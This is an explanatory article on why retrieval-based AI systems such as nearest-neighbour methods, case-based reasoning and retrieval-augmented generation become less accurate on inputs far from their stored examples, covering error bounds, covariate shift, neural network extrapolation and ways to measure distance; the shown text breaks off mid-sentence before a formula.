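# How reliable retrieval-based AI systems are on inputs far from their stored examples

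## Systems that answer from stored examples

A retrieval-based system answers a new input by finding similar examples in a stored collection and reusing what they contain. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994), an early survey, describes CASEY, a 1980s program that diagnosed heart failure using records of earlier patients. Retrieval has since become the default way to supply a language model with knowledge it did not acquire in training, such as a client's files or yesterday's news, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The accuracy of these systems depends on what the collection holds and tends to fall as new inputs grow less like the stored examples.

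### A file of past loans

Aamodt and Plaza give the everyday example of a financial consultant who advises refusing a loan after recalling a company in similar trouble. A program can do much the same. Suppose a bank keeps the files of 500 small firms that applied for loans, each recording the firm's yearly turnover, debts, years in business and the loan officer's decision. These files are the reference store, the collection that the system searches. When a bakery applies for a loan, its application is the query, the new input that needs an answer.

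The program first turns the application into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar inputs have similar lists. For a table of figures, the embedding can be little more than the figures themselves, rescaled so that turnover in the hundreds of thousands does not outweigh years in business. For text, a neural network computes the embedding, which can contain a thousand numbers. The program then computes the distance between the bakery's embedding and each of the 500 stored embeddings. The less alike two firms are, the larger the distance. The program retrieves the files with the smallest distances. If it retrieves five and the officer approved four of them, it recommends approval.

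This is the k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) method with k set to five. It takes a vote among the k closest examples when the answer is a category, and averages their values when the answer is a number, such as an interest rate.

If a satellite operator asks the same bank for a loan of two hundred million, the search still retrieves the five most similar files, even though all of them belong to shops and cafés. The vote still produces a recommendation, which looks exactly like the one for the bakery. *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning* (Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) mentions an alternative rule that retrieves only cases whose similarity to the query exceeds a set threshold. Under that rule, the search might return no files for the satellite operator.

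A learned model, which researchers also call parametric, uses the 500 files only for training. Training sets the model's parameters, for instance one weight each for turnover, debts and years in business. The model then computes every answer from those weights, so the bank could delete the files. It also produces an answer for the satellite operator, but that answer may not be better than one based on stored files.

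The satellite operator is also an out-of-distribution query, meaning that it comes from a different population than the stored examples. Distance measures how little a query resembles those examples. Out-of-distribution queries are often distant, but a query can be one without the other. A dentist's practice may have figures almost identical to a café's even though the bank has never lent to a dentist, and an unusual bakery may resemble none of the bakeries on file.

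### From copying an answer to interpreting one

*Generalization Properties of Retrieval-based Models* (Basu, Rawat and Zaheer, 2022) describes retrieval as a middle ground between kNN and learned models. In the paper's notation, a learned model computes f(x) from the query x alone, while a retrieval-based model computes f(x, R), where R is the set of examples retrieved for x. In some retrieval-based systems f can only return a stored answer, but in others it is a large learned model that uses the retrieved items to compose an answer.

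Of these systems, the semantic cache copies most directly. It stores past requests to a language model together with the responses. *MVR-cache* (2026) describes how the cache finds the earlier request nearest to the new one, then either returns the old response or calls the model again. Plain k-nearest neighbours (kNN) can produce only a slightly wider range of answers. When it votes, it can only return a label that one of the neighbours has, and when it averages, the result always stays within the range of the neighbours' values.

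Case-based reasoning, which grew out of research on human memory, stores whole episodes of problem solving. *A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications* (2025) formally defines a case as a problem, its solution and the result of that solution. Aamodt and Plaza describe the method as a cycle of four steps: retrieve the most similar case, reuse its solution, revise the proposed solution after testing it, and retain the new case for later. Reuse can include adapting the old solution to the new problem, which they say distinguishes typical case-based reasoning from methods that copy the class of the nearest example. But adaptation needs rules about the subject, and developers often chose case-based reasoning because they had no such rules. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, reports that many systems therefore only retrieved and proposed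 an old solution, leaving a person to adapt it.

A kNN-LM applies the nearest-neighbour method to predicting text. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) stored an embedding of every context in a body of text and the word that followed it. Their system finds the stored contexts nearest to the current one, turns the words that followed them into probabilities, and mixes these with the probabilities from an ordinary language model. A word that followed none of the retrieved contexts gets no probability from the store, but the language model can still predict it.

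Like the loan program, retrieval-based tabular models predict from rows of a table, but they pass the nearest rows through a neural network. The model in *TabR* (Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues, 2023) fetches the 96 training rows nearest to the query. It adds a learned correction to each row's label, based on how the query differs from that row. It then takes a weighted sum of the corrected labels, which further layers turn into a prediction.

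A system with retrieved demonstrations finds solved examples similar to the query and adds them, with their answers, to a learned model's input. Basu and colleagues cite semantic parsing, the translation of ordinary sentences into formal commands, as a task where models given such examples have outperformed much larger ones.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, usually places passages of text in the input instead. The term comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, retrieved the few closest to each question, and had a language model write an answer from the question and those passages. In the newer agentic versions that Tang and colleagues survey, the model also decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

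An agent here is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks, often with tools such as web search. Some agents keep records of their past tasks. In *Memento*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a "case bank" in which each record holds a situation, the action taken and the reward that followed, including for failures. The agent retrieves a record, a language model adapts it to the new task, and the outcome is added to the bank. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with RAG, which typically searches a fixed body of documents.

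The learned part of a retrieval system can supply some answers that the retrieved passages lack. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, and it answered 11.8% correctly in cases where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. A system that can only copy answers from the passages would score zero there. Their language model had 400 million parameters, tiny by the standards of 2026, so the figure for current systems is probably higher. However, this added ability makes errors harder to trace. Tang and colleagues point out that a score based only on final answers does not separate failures to find evidence from failures to use it.

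### Similar inputs, similar answers

All of these systems assume that similar inputs call for similar answers. Leake states this as a tenet about the world and adds a second, that the types of problem a system encounters tend to recur, so its store will usually hold something relevant. Leake and Wilson (1999) turned the two tenets into properties that a developer can check, which they called problem-solution regularity and problem-distribution regularity. They warned that neither is guaranteed. A system that starts with both may lose them as its users, tasks or surroundings change.

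Systems that answer from stored examples assume that similar inputs have related answers, but how closely related the answers must be depends on how the system uses them. A semantic cache works only if similar requests have the same answer. If a system adapts the answers it retrieves, they may differ from the correct one as long as the system can work out the difference from the inputs. Basu and colleagues base their theory on a similarly weak condition, that near any input, some simple rule does almost as well as the best complicated one.

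Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues cite a result that, in simple scenarios, similar problems have similar solutions on average, and add that experience in many real applications supports this assumption. Both kinds of support concern averages, so a system can still answer many individual queries wrongly, either because it has no similar example stored or because the similar example it has gives an answer that is wrong for the query.

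A coverage gap is a region of possible inputs for which the store holds no close example. Lewis and colleagues used a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia as their store, and one of their question sets includes "What is the weather in Volcano, CA?" Wikipedia does not carry the day's weather for a small Californian town. The search still returns the nearest passages, but the answer has to come from somewhere else. The language model can fall back on its parameters for questions that Wikipedia does not cover, as Lewis and colleagues remark, but this helps only somewhat with stable facts and very little with the weather.

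Stored examples from a new domain can narrow the gap between a model trained elsewhere and one trained on that domain. Khandelwal and colleagues tested a language model trained on Wikipedia on text from books. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. The Wikipedia model scored 34.84, against 11.89 for a model trained on books. When it could search a store of book text, the Wikipedia model improved to 20.47 without further training.

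A misleading neighbour is a stored example that looks close to the query but calls for a different answer. Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses*, describe a shopping agent that is told to buy a USB-C cable from Amazon after handling an instruction to buy 12 AAA batteries there. GPTCache, a widely known semantic cache, rates the two instructions as similar enough and returns the stored plan for the batteries. *MemBoost* (2026) calls this type of error a false hit. The right plans differ only in the name of the item, so the neighbour is still useful to a system that adapts stored answers instead of copying them. The cache that Chakraborty and colleagues built does this by storing a short program that writes the new item into the old plan.

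The distinction matters for catching errors before they do damage. In a clear coverage gap, even the nearest example is far away, so a distance limit can stop the system from answering. The batteries example passes any limit loose enough to allow ordinary paraphrases. Some failures fall between the two. If Wikipedia has an article on the town of Volcano, its embedding may be quite close to that of the question about the weather, and the coverage gap will then look like a good match.

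### Far under which measure?

How far a query is from the stored examples depends on how the inputs are represented and which formula compares them, so a different choice of either can make a distant query near. *Social Practices* (2022), a paper on modelling everyday behaviour, describes a stored morning that matches the present one except that it is 8:50 and the person is late. The two mornings are close under a measure that counts matching features but far apart under one that weights the time of day heavily. The second measure is better for deciding how fast to drive. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues note that an expert or a user may set such weights, or the system may learn them.

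Search methods can disagree about how close two texts are. Some match words exactly, so they treat a question about heart attacks as far from a passage on myocardial infarction, while a good embedding places the two close together. But Tang and colleagues consider exact matching often the safer choice for names, identifiers and pieces of code, where changing one character can change the meaning completely.

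The way a system measures similarity also affects its accuracy. At one stage in developing TabR, Gorishniy and colleagues changed only the component that scores similarity between rows, and the model's error on one dataset of 20,640 rows fell from 0.489 to 0.418. A plain neural network without retrieval had an error of 0.499, so retrieval had barely helped before the change.

Even a well-chosen similarity measure may rank the stored examples in the wrong order for the purpose. Several researchers reviewed by Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues doubt that the most similar case is always the most useful, because a less similar case may be easier to adapt.

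## Why accuracy falls with distance

When the bank uses kNN to predict a new firm's interest rate, it averages the rates of neighbouring firms. Those firms' correct rates may differ from the new firm's, and the resulting error can grow with distance. Each rate on file also partly reflects chance, such as which loan officer handled the case. The error from chance doesn't necessarily grow with distance, and it shrinks as k grows.

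### Bias and variance

Let f(x) be the correct rate for a firm x, and suppose that f changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Each rate on file equals f for that firm plus some noise, which averages zero, has variance σ² and is independent from one firm to the next. The error of the kNN prediction then splits into two averages:

prediction − f(x) = average of (f(neighbour) − f(x)) + average of the neighbours' noise

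No term in the first average can be larger than L times that neighbour's distance. The whole average, which statisticians call the bias, is therefore at most L times the neighbours' mean distance. The second average has variance σ²/k, because averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k. Adding the squared bias to the variance gives a limit on the error:

expected squared error ≤ (L × mean distance)² + σ²/k

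With L = 2, σ² = 1 and k = 5, the limit is 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.24 when the neighbours' mean distance is 0.1, and 36 + 0.2 = 36.2 when it is 3. Raising k to 50 would cut the noise term to 0.02 but increase the bias term, because it would bring in neighbours from farther away.

*Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) uses the more general assumption that the correct answer changes by at most a constant times the distance raised to a power α between 0 and 1. A smaller α allows more abrupt changes. When α is one half, for example, neighbours must be a quarter as far away to halve the limit on bias.

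The formula gives an upper bound on the error, so a distant query can still get a good answer. If f is flat between the neighbours and the query, the bias is zero at any distance. A yes-or-no answer can also be right when the estimated probability is wrong. Kpotufe and Martinet note that a vote picks the less likely answer only when the estimated probability is off by at least the gap between the true probability and one half. If the bank would approve 95% of firms like the applicant, the estimate has to be off by at least 45 percentage points for the vote to go wrong. Accuracy can therefore hold steady over some distance and then drop.

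Retrieval-based systems with a learned component face a similar trade-off. Basu and colleagues studied a system that fits a small model to the examples within some radius of the query. Some terms in their upper bound on the system's error grow with the radius, while another shrinks as more examples fall inside it. The bound assumes that queries come from the same population as the stored examples.

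### Where new examples land

Adding examples to the store lowers the bias only if some of them are closer to the query than the current neighbours. The bank could add 10,000 cafés to its files without improving its answer to the satellite operator.

When inputs have many independent features, even stored examples of the right kind are rarely close to a new input. If n examples are spread evenly over a cube with d dimensions, the typical distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples, or 4 times as many in two dimensions and about a million times in twenty.

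Real data usually vary in far fewer directions than their embeddings have numbers. Otherwise, by the count above, text embeddings with a thousand numbers would be unworkable. Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, proved that the error of one nearest-neighbour method depends on the number of directions in which the data vary, called the intrinsic dimension.

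High dimension also makes learning harder for models that do not retrieve. A common kind of neural network approximates a curve by joining straight pieces. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Exactness at Inference* that keeping the error below ε in d dimensions takes on the order of ε^(−d/2) pieces. For an error of 0.01, that means roughly ten pieces in one dimension and ten billion in ten dimensions, and the network needs data to place them.

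### Two truths that fit the same data

Suppose the stored points lie on the line y = x for x from 0 to 1, and the query is x = 3. The nearest stored point is at x = 1, so the nearest-neighbour method returns 1. A straight line fitted to the points predicts 3. Which prediction is better depends on how y varies with x beyond x = 1, where there are no stored points.

| If the truth is | Correct answer at x = 3 | Error of nearest neighbour | Error of fitted line |
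|---|---|---|---|
| y = x everywhere | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| y = x up to 1, then level at 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both true functions change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the query is 2 units from the nearest point, so the nearest neighbour's bias is at most 2 in each case. Its error is 2 under the first function and 0 under the second. More points between 0 and 1 would not change either answer. The fitted line does better only if the straight trend it assumes continues beyond the data.

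Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, proved a general version of this. Their result covers two candidate truths that nearly agree wherever training data exist, and assumes independent samples with normally distributed noise. Any method of choosing between the candidates from those data, including the usual check on held-out examples, has at most a Φ(√n × gap / 2σ) probability of choosing correctly when a particular one of the two is true. Here n is the number of examples, the gap is the typical difference between the candidates within the data, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 500 examples, a gap of 0.01 and σ of 0.5, the limit is about 59%. In the example above the gap is zero, so the limit is 50%.

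Data from just past the boundary can show which candidate is true. A stored point at x = 1.5 would have the value 1.5 under the first candidate and 1 under the second. Aguilar and colleagues prove that even a narrow strip of such data can distinguish the candidates if it contains enough points relative to the noise.

They also trained neural networks on the sine function between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. A network given x itself had an average error of 156% of the true values' average size. An identical network given sin x and cos x had an error of 0.3%. Those two inputs repeat every 2π, so test points that were far from the training points in x were close to them in sin x and cos x. However, a ninth-degree polynomial also stays within about 1% of the sine over the training range, then diverges steeply from it. If that polynomial had been the true function, the second network's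 error would have been 99.8%.

A model can also acquire such an assumption during earlier training. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, continued the sine with an error of 8.9% without any special inputs. But it also continued the polynomial as if it were a sine, with an error of 99.8%.

Even with a suitable representation, a model can still be inaccurate far from its training data. In another of their experiments, the true function was y = x², with training data between 1 and 2 and test points between 2 and 10. Taking logarithms of both x and y turns this curve into a straight line, and a line fitted to the logarithms had an error of 3.2%. TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts new rows of a table from the rows in its input, had an error of 85.4% on the same logarithms because its predictions stayed within the range of the training answers. A kNN average cannot go outside that range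 either.

### How neural networks continue past their data

Most neural networks have no stated assumption about what lies beyond their data. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) attributes their poor extrapolation to the fact that flexible models make almost no assumptions about the process that generated the data. But each network still extrapolates in a particular way, which depends on its architecture and training.

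In a ReLU network, each unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one on unchanged, so the network's output consists of straight pieces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the output approaches a straight line along any direction away from the origin. Its slope approaches a fixed value, and the difference shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. The theorem assumes a two-layer network of unlimited width, trained by gradient descent on squared error in very small steps. In experiments with networks of ordinary size and various depths, the output also approached a straight line almost immediately outside the training range. The networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

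Under the same assumptions, Xu and colleagues proved that if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin, then with enough data the network recovers a linear function everywhere. In one dimension, this requires data on both sides of zero. The stored points between 0 and 1 do not meet this condition, so the theorem does not guarantee that a ReLU network would output 3 at x = 3, even if y = x holds everywhere.

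Xu and colleagues' models extrapolated better when the right nonlinear step was built in. Networks whose units compute the tanh function extrapolated well when the target function was also tanh and the training range was wide enough, but not on other functions. Graph neural networks, which pass information along a graph's links, predicted shortest paths on unfamiliar graphs once the architecture and inputs contained the nonlinear operation the task needs.

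Rocha and colleagues trained three networks on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the ReLU network continued at roughly its slope at the edge, following about 6x − 9 on the right. At x = 6 this gives 27, while the correct answer is 36 and the nearest neighbour gives 9. The sigmoid network, whose units have bounded outputs, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The third network used GELU units, which are common in language models, and returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct answer is 40,000. The ReLU and GELU networks, whose outputs kept growing, stayed closer to x² than the nearest neighbour would, but their errors still grew without limit. If the true function had levelled off at 9 outside the training range, the nearest neighbour would have been right.

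Rocha and colleagues conclude that a ReLU network extrapolates exactly only if the true function is made of straight pieces and the training data include every corner between them. Such a network can learn the absolute value of x, which has one corner, and compute it at any distance from the training data. But a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth cannot predict the other 47.

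Many networks instead drift towards a constant prediction. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text models on eight datasets. They measured how unfamiliar the test inputs were by how well a separate, simple classifier could tell them from the training inputs. As inputs became less familiar, predictions moved towards the single answer that would minimise the training loss if given for every input. For a classifier, that answer is the share of each label in the training data. A network trained on loan files with 70% approvals would tend towards a 70% probability of approval for very unfamiliar firms.

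Kang and colleagues trace this to the later layers, whose weights respond mainly to the patterns that training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so their signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the constants that each layer adds, which together give roughly the best answer the model could give if it had to use the same one for every input. Outputs tend to drift toward this answer, but there are exceptions, such as images altered on purpose to mislead the model.

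The two findings apply to different networks. Rocha and colleagues expect errors to grow without limit when the output is an unrestricted number, the input has few dimensions and no layer rescales its signals. A classifier's outputs cannot grow without limit because they are probabilities, which favours the drift towards a middling answer. High-dimensional inputs and rescaling layers also favour this drift. Rocha and colleagues consider it more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible answer attracts less suspicion than an absurd one.

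Learned models can also lose accuracy with distance, much as retrieval-based ones do. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits recognised some printed digits fairly well and others poorly, and that it got worse as inputs moved farther from the training data. Accuracy was higher where the test inputs resembled the training inputs under a similarity computed from the network's gradients. Decision trees that give one fixed answer per branch keep giving the same answer as inputs move beyond the training data (*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, 2026), so a learned model can even give the same answer as the nearest neighbour, 1 at x = 3.

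Trained networks may stay accurate farther from their training data than theory guarantees. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives how far beyond the training range polynomials and deep networks can extrapolate stably, depending on how regular the true function is. It also notes that networks in scientific computing often remain accurate much farther out than pessimistic guarantees imply. Direct comparisons on the same inputs are needed to show whether kNN or learned models lose more accuracy in practice.

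### When queries come from a different population

The bias formula applies to one query at a time, but a developer usually wants to know how a system will perform on an entire new population, such as when a bank that has lent to shops starts lending to manufacturers. Most of the theory assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to any given input, or the probability of each answer, stays the same.

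Kpotufe and Martinet measure the difficulty of such a change with the transfer exponent, γ. It describes how quickly the share of the stored population within distance r of a typical query can fall, relative to the share of the query population there, as r shrinks. If γ is 0, the stored share never falls below a fixed fraction of the query share. If γ is 1, halving r can halve the ratio of the stored share to the query share, and if γ is 2, it can cut that ratio to a quarter. If some queries fall where the stored population has nothing, γ is infinite.

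The exponent γ can change when the stored examples and the queries are swapped. It is 1 when the examples fill a cube and the queries lie on a flat slice through it, but infinite when the examples lie on the slice and the queries fill the cube. Similarly, files on every kind of firm can help with bakeries, but files on bakeries alone do not cover every kind of firm.

The main theorem shows how useful the old examples are for the new population. It assumes yes-or-no answers, covariate shift, a bounded input space, a probability of "yes" that changes gradually, and queries that spread fairly evenly over their own region. Suppose the inputs are two-dimensional, the probability changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, and any number of cases can be close to even odds. Then, up to a constant factor, 10,000 old examples are as useful as about 10,000 examples from the new population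 if γ is 0, and about 100 if γ is 4.

A kNN classifier with a suitable k achieves the resulting error rate. Kpotufe and Martinet also proved that, in the worst case, no other classifier, including a learned model, can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, even with exact knowledge of both input populations. A model can do better only if it makes a stronger assumption than gradual change, such as the straight line in the example, and that assumption is true.

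The transfer exponent becomes infinite if even one small region has no stored examples, or if inputs have no upper limit, as with a firm's turnover. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) replaces it with a measure that averages over queries and gives more weight to those in sparse parts of the store. The paper's theorem covers numerical answers and a version of kNN that adapts to each query. It assumes covariate shift, a bounded function that changes gradually, noise with few extreme values, and populations whose density changes little within small neighbourhoods, which includes exponential distributions but not normal ones.

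Suppose turnover is the only input and follows an exponential distribution, and the correct answer changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of turnover. Halving the upper limit on squared error then takes about three times as many stored examples if the queries have the same average turnover as the stored firms, about four times as many if their average is twice as high, and about a thousand times as many if it is ten times as high. These figures follow from Zamolodtchikov's rates, leaving out logarithmic factors.

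Viel studied an easier task, estimating an average over the whole new population, such as the mean interest rate that new applicants should pay. For each unlabelled query, the method averages the answers of the nearest stored examples. It enters zero if those neighbours lie beyond a fixed radius because, Viel argues, distant observations provide no useful information about a function known only to be smooth. The simplest version of the theorem assumes that the function is bounded and changes gradually, and that the noise has limited variance. It allows very large inputs to be more common among queries than in the store, within a limit. Under these conditions, the estimated average approaches the correct one as the samples grow. The average can be accurate even when individual answers are poor, because their random errors largely cancel.

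All of these results assume that the old answers remain correct. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption for systems with retrieved demonstrations. It treats the model as a nearest-neighbour vote on yes-or-no questions and gives an upper bound on how much more error the model makes than the best possible classifier. The bound has three parts. The first shrinks as the store grows, and the second shrinks as the system retrieves more examples. The third, ε, does not shrink. It is the share of queries for which the store's answers are unreliable, for example because they favour the opposite label.

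Their theorem also requires that stored examples and queries occur at comparable rates wherever queries occur. This rules out coverage gaps, so the theorem addresses misleading neighbours. In the worst case, any method that uses only the store has an extra error of at least ε/2.

The store may need to be very large before the error due to distance becomes negligible. If the answers change gradually and the examples spread evenly over d dimensions, the required size grows as n^(1 + d/2), where n is the number of retrieved examples. For n = 16, ignoring constant factors, that is 64 stored examples in one dimension and about 17 million in ten.

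Zhu and colleagues tested the prediction on sentences that several people had rated for sentiment, with about 40% disagreement. They used a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to predict one person's ratings. Retrieving similar sentences from that person's own ratings worked much better than choosing among them at random. As the store filled with other people's ratings, retrieval got steadily worse, until it was less accurate than using random examples from the right person. Using a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, did not remove the problem. A small store with the right answers can therefore work better than a large one that mixes in other people's answers.

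### Answers that get noisier with distance

The bias–variance formula assumed that every stored answer was equally noisy, but in text retrieval, lower-ranked passages are less likely to contain the answer. *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation* had already shown that a model needs fewer examples when they are better aligned with the query. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) added noise that depends on distance.

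The model is much simpler than a real RAG system. The true relation is linear, the inputs and noise follow normal distributions, and a single layer of linear attention makes the prediction. This layer sums the contributions of all examples without giving unreliable ones less weight. Each retrieved input equals the query plus a random offset.

If all retrieved answers are equally noisy and the offsets are small, retrieving more examples reduces the error from noise, but another part of the error levels off above zero. In a second version, Guo and colleagues let the squared distance grow as a power q of an example's rank, and the noise variance grows in proportion to the squared distance. As more examples are retrieved, the error from noise grows without limit if q is above 0.5, and the bias does so for any q above 0. In a third version, distant examples are more likely to have a very noisy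 answer, but the size of the noise is capped, so the error from noise grows without limit only if q is above 1. In the second and third versions, retrieving more examples eventually does harm.

Guo and colleagues tested these predictions on two language models, ATLAS and RAVEN, using 1,000 questions from each of two standard question sets. Adding more retrieved questions with their answers first raised accuracy and then lowered it, while adding more Wikipedia passages raised it slowly and steadily. Input length alone does not explain the decline, since the passages also made the input longer. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to Wikipedia being much larger than the set of solved questions, so that more of its passages remain relevant further down the ranking.

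Lad and Hao (2026), in *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, trace the growing error to how the attention layer combines examples. They used the same kind of distance-dependent noise but also fitted an ordinary least-squares line to the examples. As the number of examples rises, the attention layer's bias grows without limit while the line's error keeps shrinking, assuming that retrieval finds data from the right task and the number of dimensions stays fixed. Distant examples have noisier answers, but they also cover a wider range of inputs, which helps to estimate the slope. This helps only if the relation stays linear out to those examples. If it levels off, as in the second row of the table, these examples can pull the line away from the correct answer near the query.

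## Choosing a measure of distance

Bounds on retrieval error depend on the distance between two inputs but don't specify how to compute it. A developer has to choose a representation of the inputs, a formula for comparing two of them, and a way to combine the distances to many stored examples into one number. The resulting measure is useful only if it predicts where the system makes errors.

### Representing the inputs

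If a representation leaves out a difference between two inputs, no distance formula can recover it. Chemists often describe a molecule by a fingerprint, a list of ones and zeros that records which small groups of bonded atoms it contains. Maleic acid and fumaric acid have the same bonds but different shapes, and only maleic acid dissolves readily in water. Toney, Farnood and colleagues (2026) report in *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory* that the usual fingerprints are identical for the two acids, so the distance between them is zero. Their own fingerprint, computed from the atoms' positions in space, gives the acids a similarity of 0.869, where 1 means identical.

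The best representation also depends on what the system has to predict. Toney and colleagues predicted seven properties of molecules by averaging the values of each molecule's five nearest neighbours. Their spatial fingerprint gave the best ranking for five properties, and a standard fingerprint did better for the other two, both properties of metal complexes. But software could compute the standard fingerprint for only 73% of those complexes, so the two fingerprints were not tested on quite the same molecules. The missing 27% are also a problem because a system cannot measure the distance to a query it cannot represent, however unusual that query is.

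A learned model can also supply the representation. In *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues (2020) used the 300 numbers that a network computes just before its output. Unlike a fixed fingerprint, these numbers reflect what the network learned to use for its task.

### Comparing two inputs

For lists of numbers, the most familiar formula is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two points. Cosine similarity, which is common for text embeddings, compares only their directions:

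cosine similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. Suppose the bank records turnover and debts in rescaled units, and two firms have the values (2, 1) and (4, 2). Their cosine similarity is 10 / (2.24 × 4.47) = 1, so their cosine distance (one minus the similarity) is zero. Their Euclidean distance is 2.24. Cosine distance would suit the bank if only the ratio of debts to turnover mattered, but not if the firm's size did.

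Tanimoto similarity compares two sets of features, such as the groups of atoms in two fingerprints:

Tanimoto similarity(A, B) = number of features in both / number of features in at least one

If one molecule has four features, another has five and they share three, their similarity is 3/6 = 0.5. The distance is usually one minus the similarity, but Hirschfeld and colleagues used the negative base-2 logarithm of the similarity, which is 1 for a similarity of 0.5 and 3 for a similarity of 0.125. The logarithm leaves the order of the neighbours unchanged but gives very dissimilar ones more weight in an average.

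### From many distances to one number

Let d₁ be the distance from the query to its nearest stored example, d₂ the distance to the next nearest, and so on. A developer can use d₁ alone, the distance dₖ to the k-th nearest, or the mean:

mean distance to the k nearest = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

The distance to the nearest example and the mean distance to the nearest few can rank queries differently. If one query has neighbours at 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and another has five neighbours at 0.3, the first is closer by nearest distance (0.1 against 0.3) but farther by mean distance (0.8 against 0.3). The nearest distance makes sense for a semantic cache, which returns a single stored answer. The mean is more natural for a kNN system that averages five answers, because the upper bound on the system's bias grows with the mean distance. Hirschfeld and colleagues averaged over eight neighbours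 because a single stray example can distort the nearest distance.

Another option is to average the vectors from the query to its neighbours and take the length of the result. The length is small when the neighbours surround the query, because the vectors largely cancel, and large when they all lie on one side. Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, explain that this measure was meant to reveal extrapolation.

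In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025) prefer local density. Their method places a small bump over every stored example and adds up the heights of the bumps at the query, so a low total means that few examples are nearby. A query beside one stray example counts as more remote than a query beside a hundred, even if both are equally far from their nearest example. They also criticise the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data, because it can include empty regions, such as the middle of a ring of examples.

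A count can also serve as a distance. The developer might count the stored examples within some radius of the query, or those that share a known trait with it, such as a protein family. *QT-Net* (2026), which predicts properties of molecules atom by atom, counts the atoms in a molecule that are rare relative to the training data. With 160 training molecules, the error for molecules with at least three rare atoms was 1.3 to 1.4 times the error for molecules with none. This ratio rose to between 1.8 and 1.9 with the full training set.

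When inputs have several parts, how distances are combined can matter more than the basic formula. Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *CaliPPer*, studied models that predict whether a receptor on an immune cell will bind a given protein fragment. Each input consists of the fragment and two chains of the receptor, all written as strings of letters. Edit distance counts the letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. The average edit distance to all training examples, using one chain only, had an absolute correlation of 0.43 with the models' performance. A measure that also used edit distance, but weighted all three parts and was based on near neighbours, reached 0.87.

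Zheng and colleagues credit the weighting, but their baseline also lacked the search for near neighbours, so the comparison does not separate their effects. Both figures are correlations across groups of predictions. Averaging within a group removes much of the noise, so distance would correlate less strongly with the error of single predictions.

### The applicability domain

Chemists call the region of inputs in which a model's predictions are reliable its applicability domain. According to *Study of the Applicability Domain of the QSAR Classification Models*, a defined domain is one of five principles the OECD set for models that predict a molecule's properties from its structure. A developer picks a measure and a limit, and a query below the limit counts as inside the domain. The idea also applies to learned models, where the training set takes the place of the reference store. *Scikit-fingerprints*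 (2026), a software library for chemists, offers 11 methods, including nearest-neighbour distance, distance from the centre of the data and convex hulls.

Klingspohn and colleagues distinguish novelty measures, which use only the inputs, from confidence measures, which also use the model that makes the prediction. A prediction can be unreliable because the query is far from the data or because it lies close to the boundary between two answers. For example, a prediction about a café may be unreliable even when the bank has many similar firms on file, if it approved half of them. A confidence measure, such as the share of neighbours that agree, detects this problem, while a novelty measure does not.

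### Testing whether error rises with distance

To test a measure, a developer runs the system on held-out items, which have known answers but are not in the store or the training data, and checks whether error rises with distance. *ToxLens* (2026), a system that predicts whether molecules are toxic, splits its test molecules into quarters by their Tanimoto similarity to the most similar training molecule. It reports AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic molecule above a randomly chosen harmless one. Average AUROC rose from 0.77 in the least similar quarter to 0.86 in the most similar. It rose from 0.71 to 0.96 on one type of toxicity but changed little on another, the Ames test for genetic damage, so how informative a measure is can depend on the question.

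Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, condenses this comparison into one number. It is 1 if error always rises with distance, about 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if error always falls. For n items without ties, the formula is:

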